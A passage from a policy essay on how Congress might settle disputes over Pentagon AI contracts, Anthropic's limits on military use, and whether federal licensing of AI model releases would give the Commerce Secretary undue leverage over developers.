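Each of these bills addresses whether a model is safe enough to release. None would stop the Pentagon from insisting on "any lawful use", narrow Section 4713, or settle whether the Defense Production Act covers safeguards, so those changes need separate legislation.

The obvious place for legislation is the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Section 3252 began in the bill for 2011, and the bill for 2019 barred agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Axios reported in the spring, when Google signed its classified contract, that Congress had stalled on military AI. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Legislators would learn from such reports how military AI fails, which they may now learn only from the press, but the reports would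 not determine who may set the limits on its use.

Congress could settle parts of the dispute with a short provision saying that a supplier's published contract terms are not a supply-chain risk, or that officials must hear from an American company before excluding it. It could also adopt Anthropic's position by making human control over lethal force a statutory duty instead of a Pentagon directive, and by requiring agencies to get a warrant for data they now buy. The House passed a bill on purchased data in 2024, but it never became law. If Congress adopted those rules, a contract term allowing "any lawful use" would be much less dangerous, because the uses Amodei feared would be unlawful. Legislation would also greatly strengthen the Pentagon's argument that elected officials should decide these questions.

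### Would a licence strengthen the same officials?

Critics of licensing can object that it would give more power to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter to Anthropic. All three bills put the regulator in his department, so he would have a decision to make before every major release and could use it as leverage. Courts would also give him more latitude, because under Justice Jackson's analysis in the steel case, an official is in the strongest legal position when acting under a statute. Congress could try to make the regulator independent of the White House, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that Congress may not stop the President from dismissing the sole head of a powerful agency.

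Published law does not prevent informal pressure either. American broadcasters hold licences under a detailed statute that provides for hearings and appeals and forbids the Federal Communications Commission to censor. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said the matter could go "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended Kimmel's programme within hours, although no licence had been revoked, and brought it back the following week. An AI developer with a model awaiting approval would be at least as vulnerable to such pressure.

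Supporters of licensing can reply that officials already have this leverage, as Lutnick showed with one letter, and that a statute could at least make him state his findings and let a judge review them. But this would work only if the licence replaced the old powers. If Commerce could refuse a release under the new law and still send an export letter after losing in court, companies would face both. Courts are reluctant to assume that a new statute repeals an old one without saying so. Congress would therefore have to state that the licensing process is the only way to hold back a model on safety grounds, perhaps with a short emergency exception that expires unless a judge extends it.

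Congress would also have to forbid any condition on the opinions a model expresses, and allow a model's release if the regulator misses its deadline. Carr's remark shows that even these rules would not protect a company from a regulator's hints. They would give the company something to lose by obeying, though, because a developer that knew its approval was due on a fixed date could wait for it instead.
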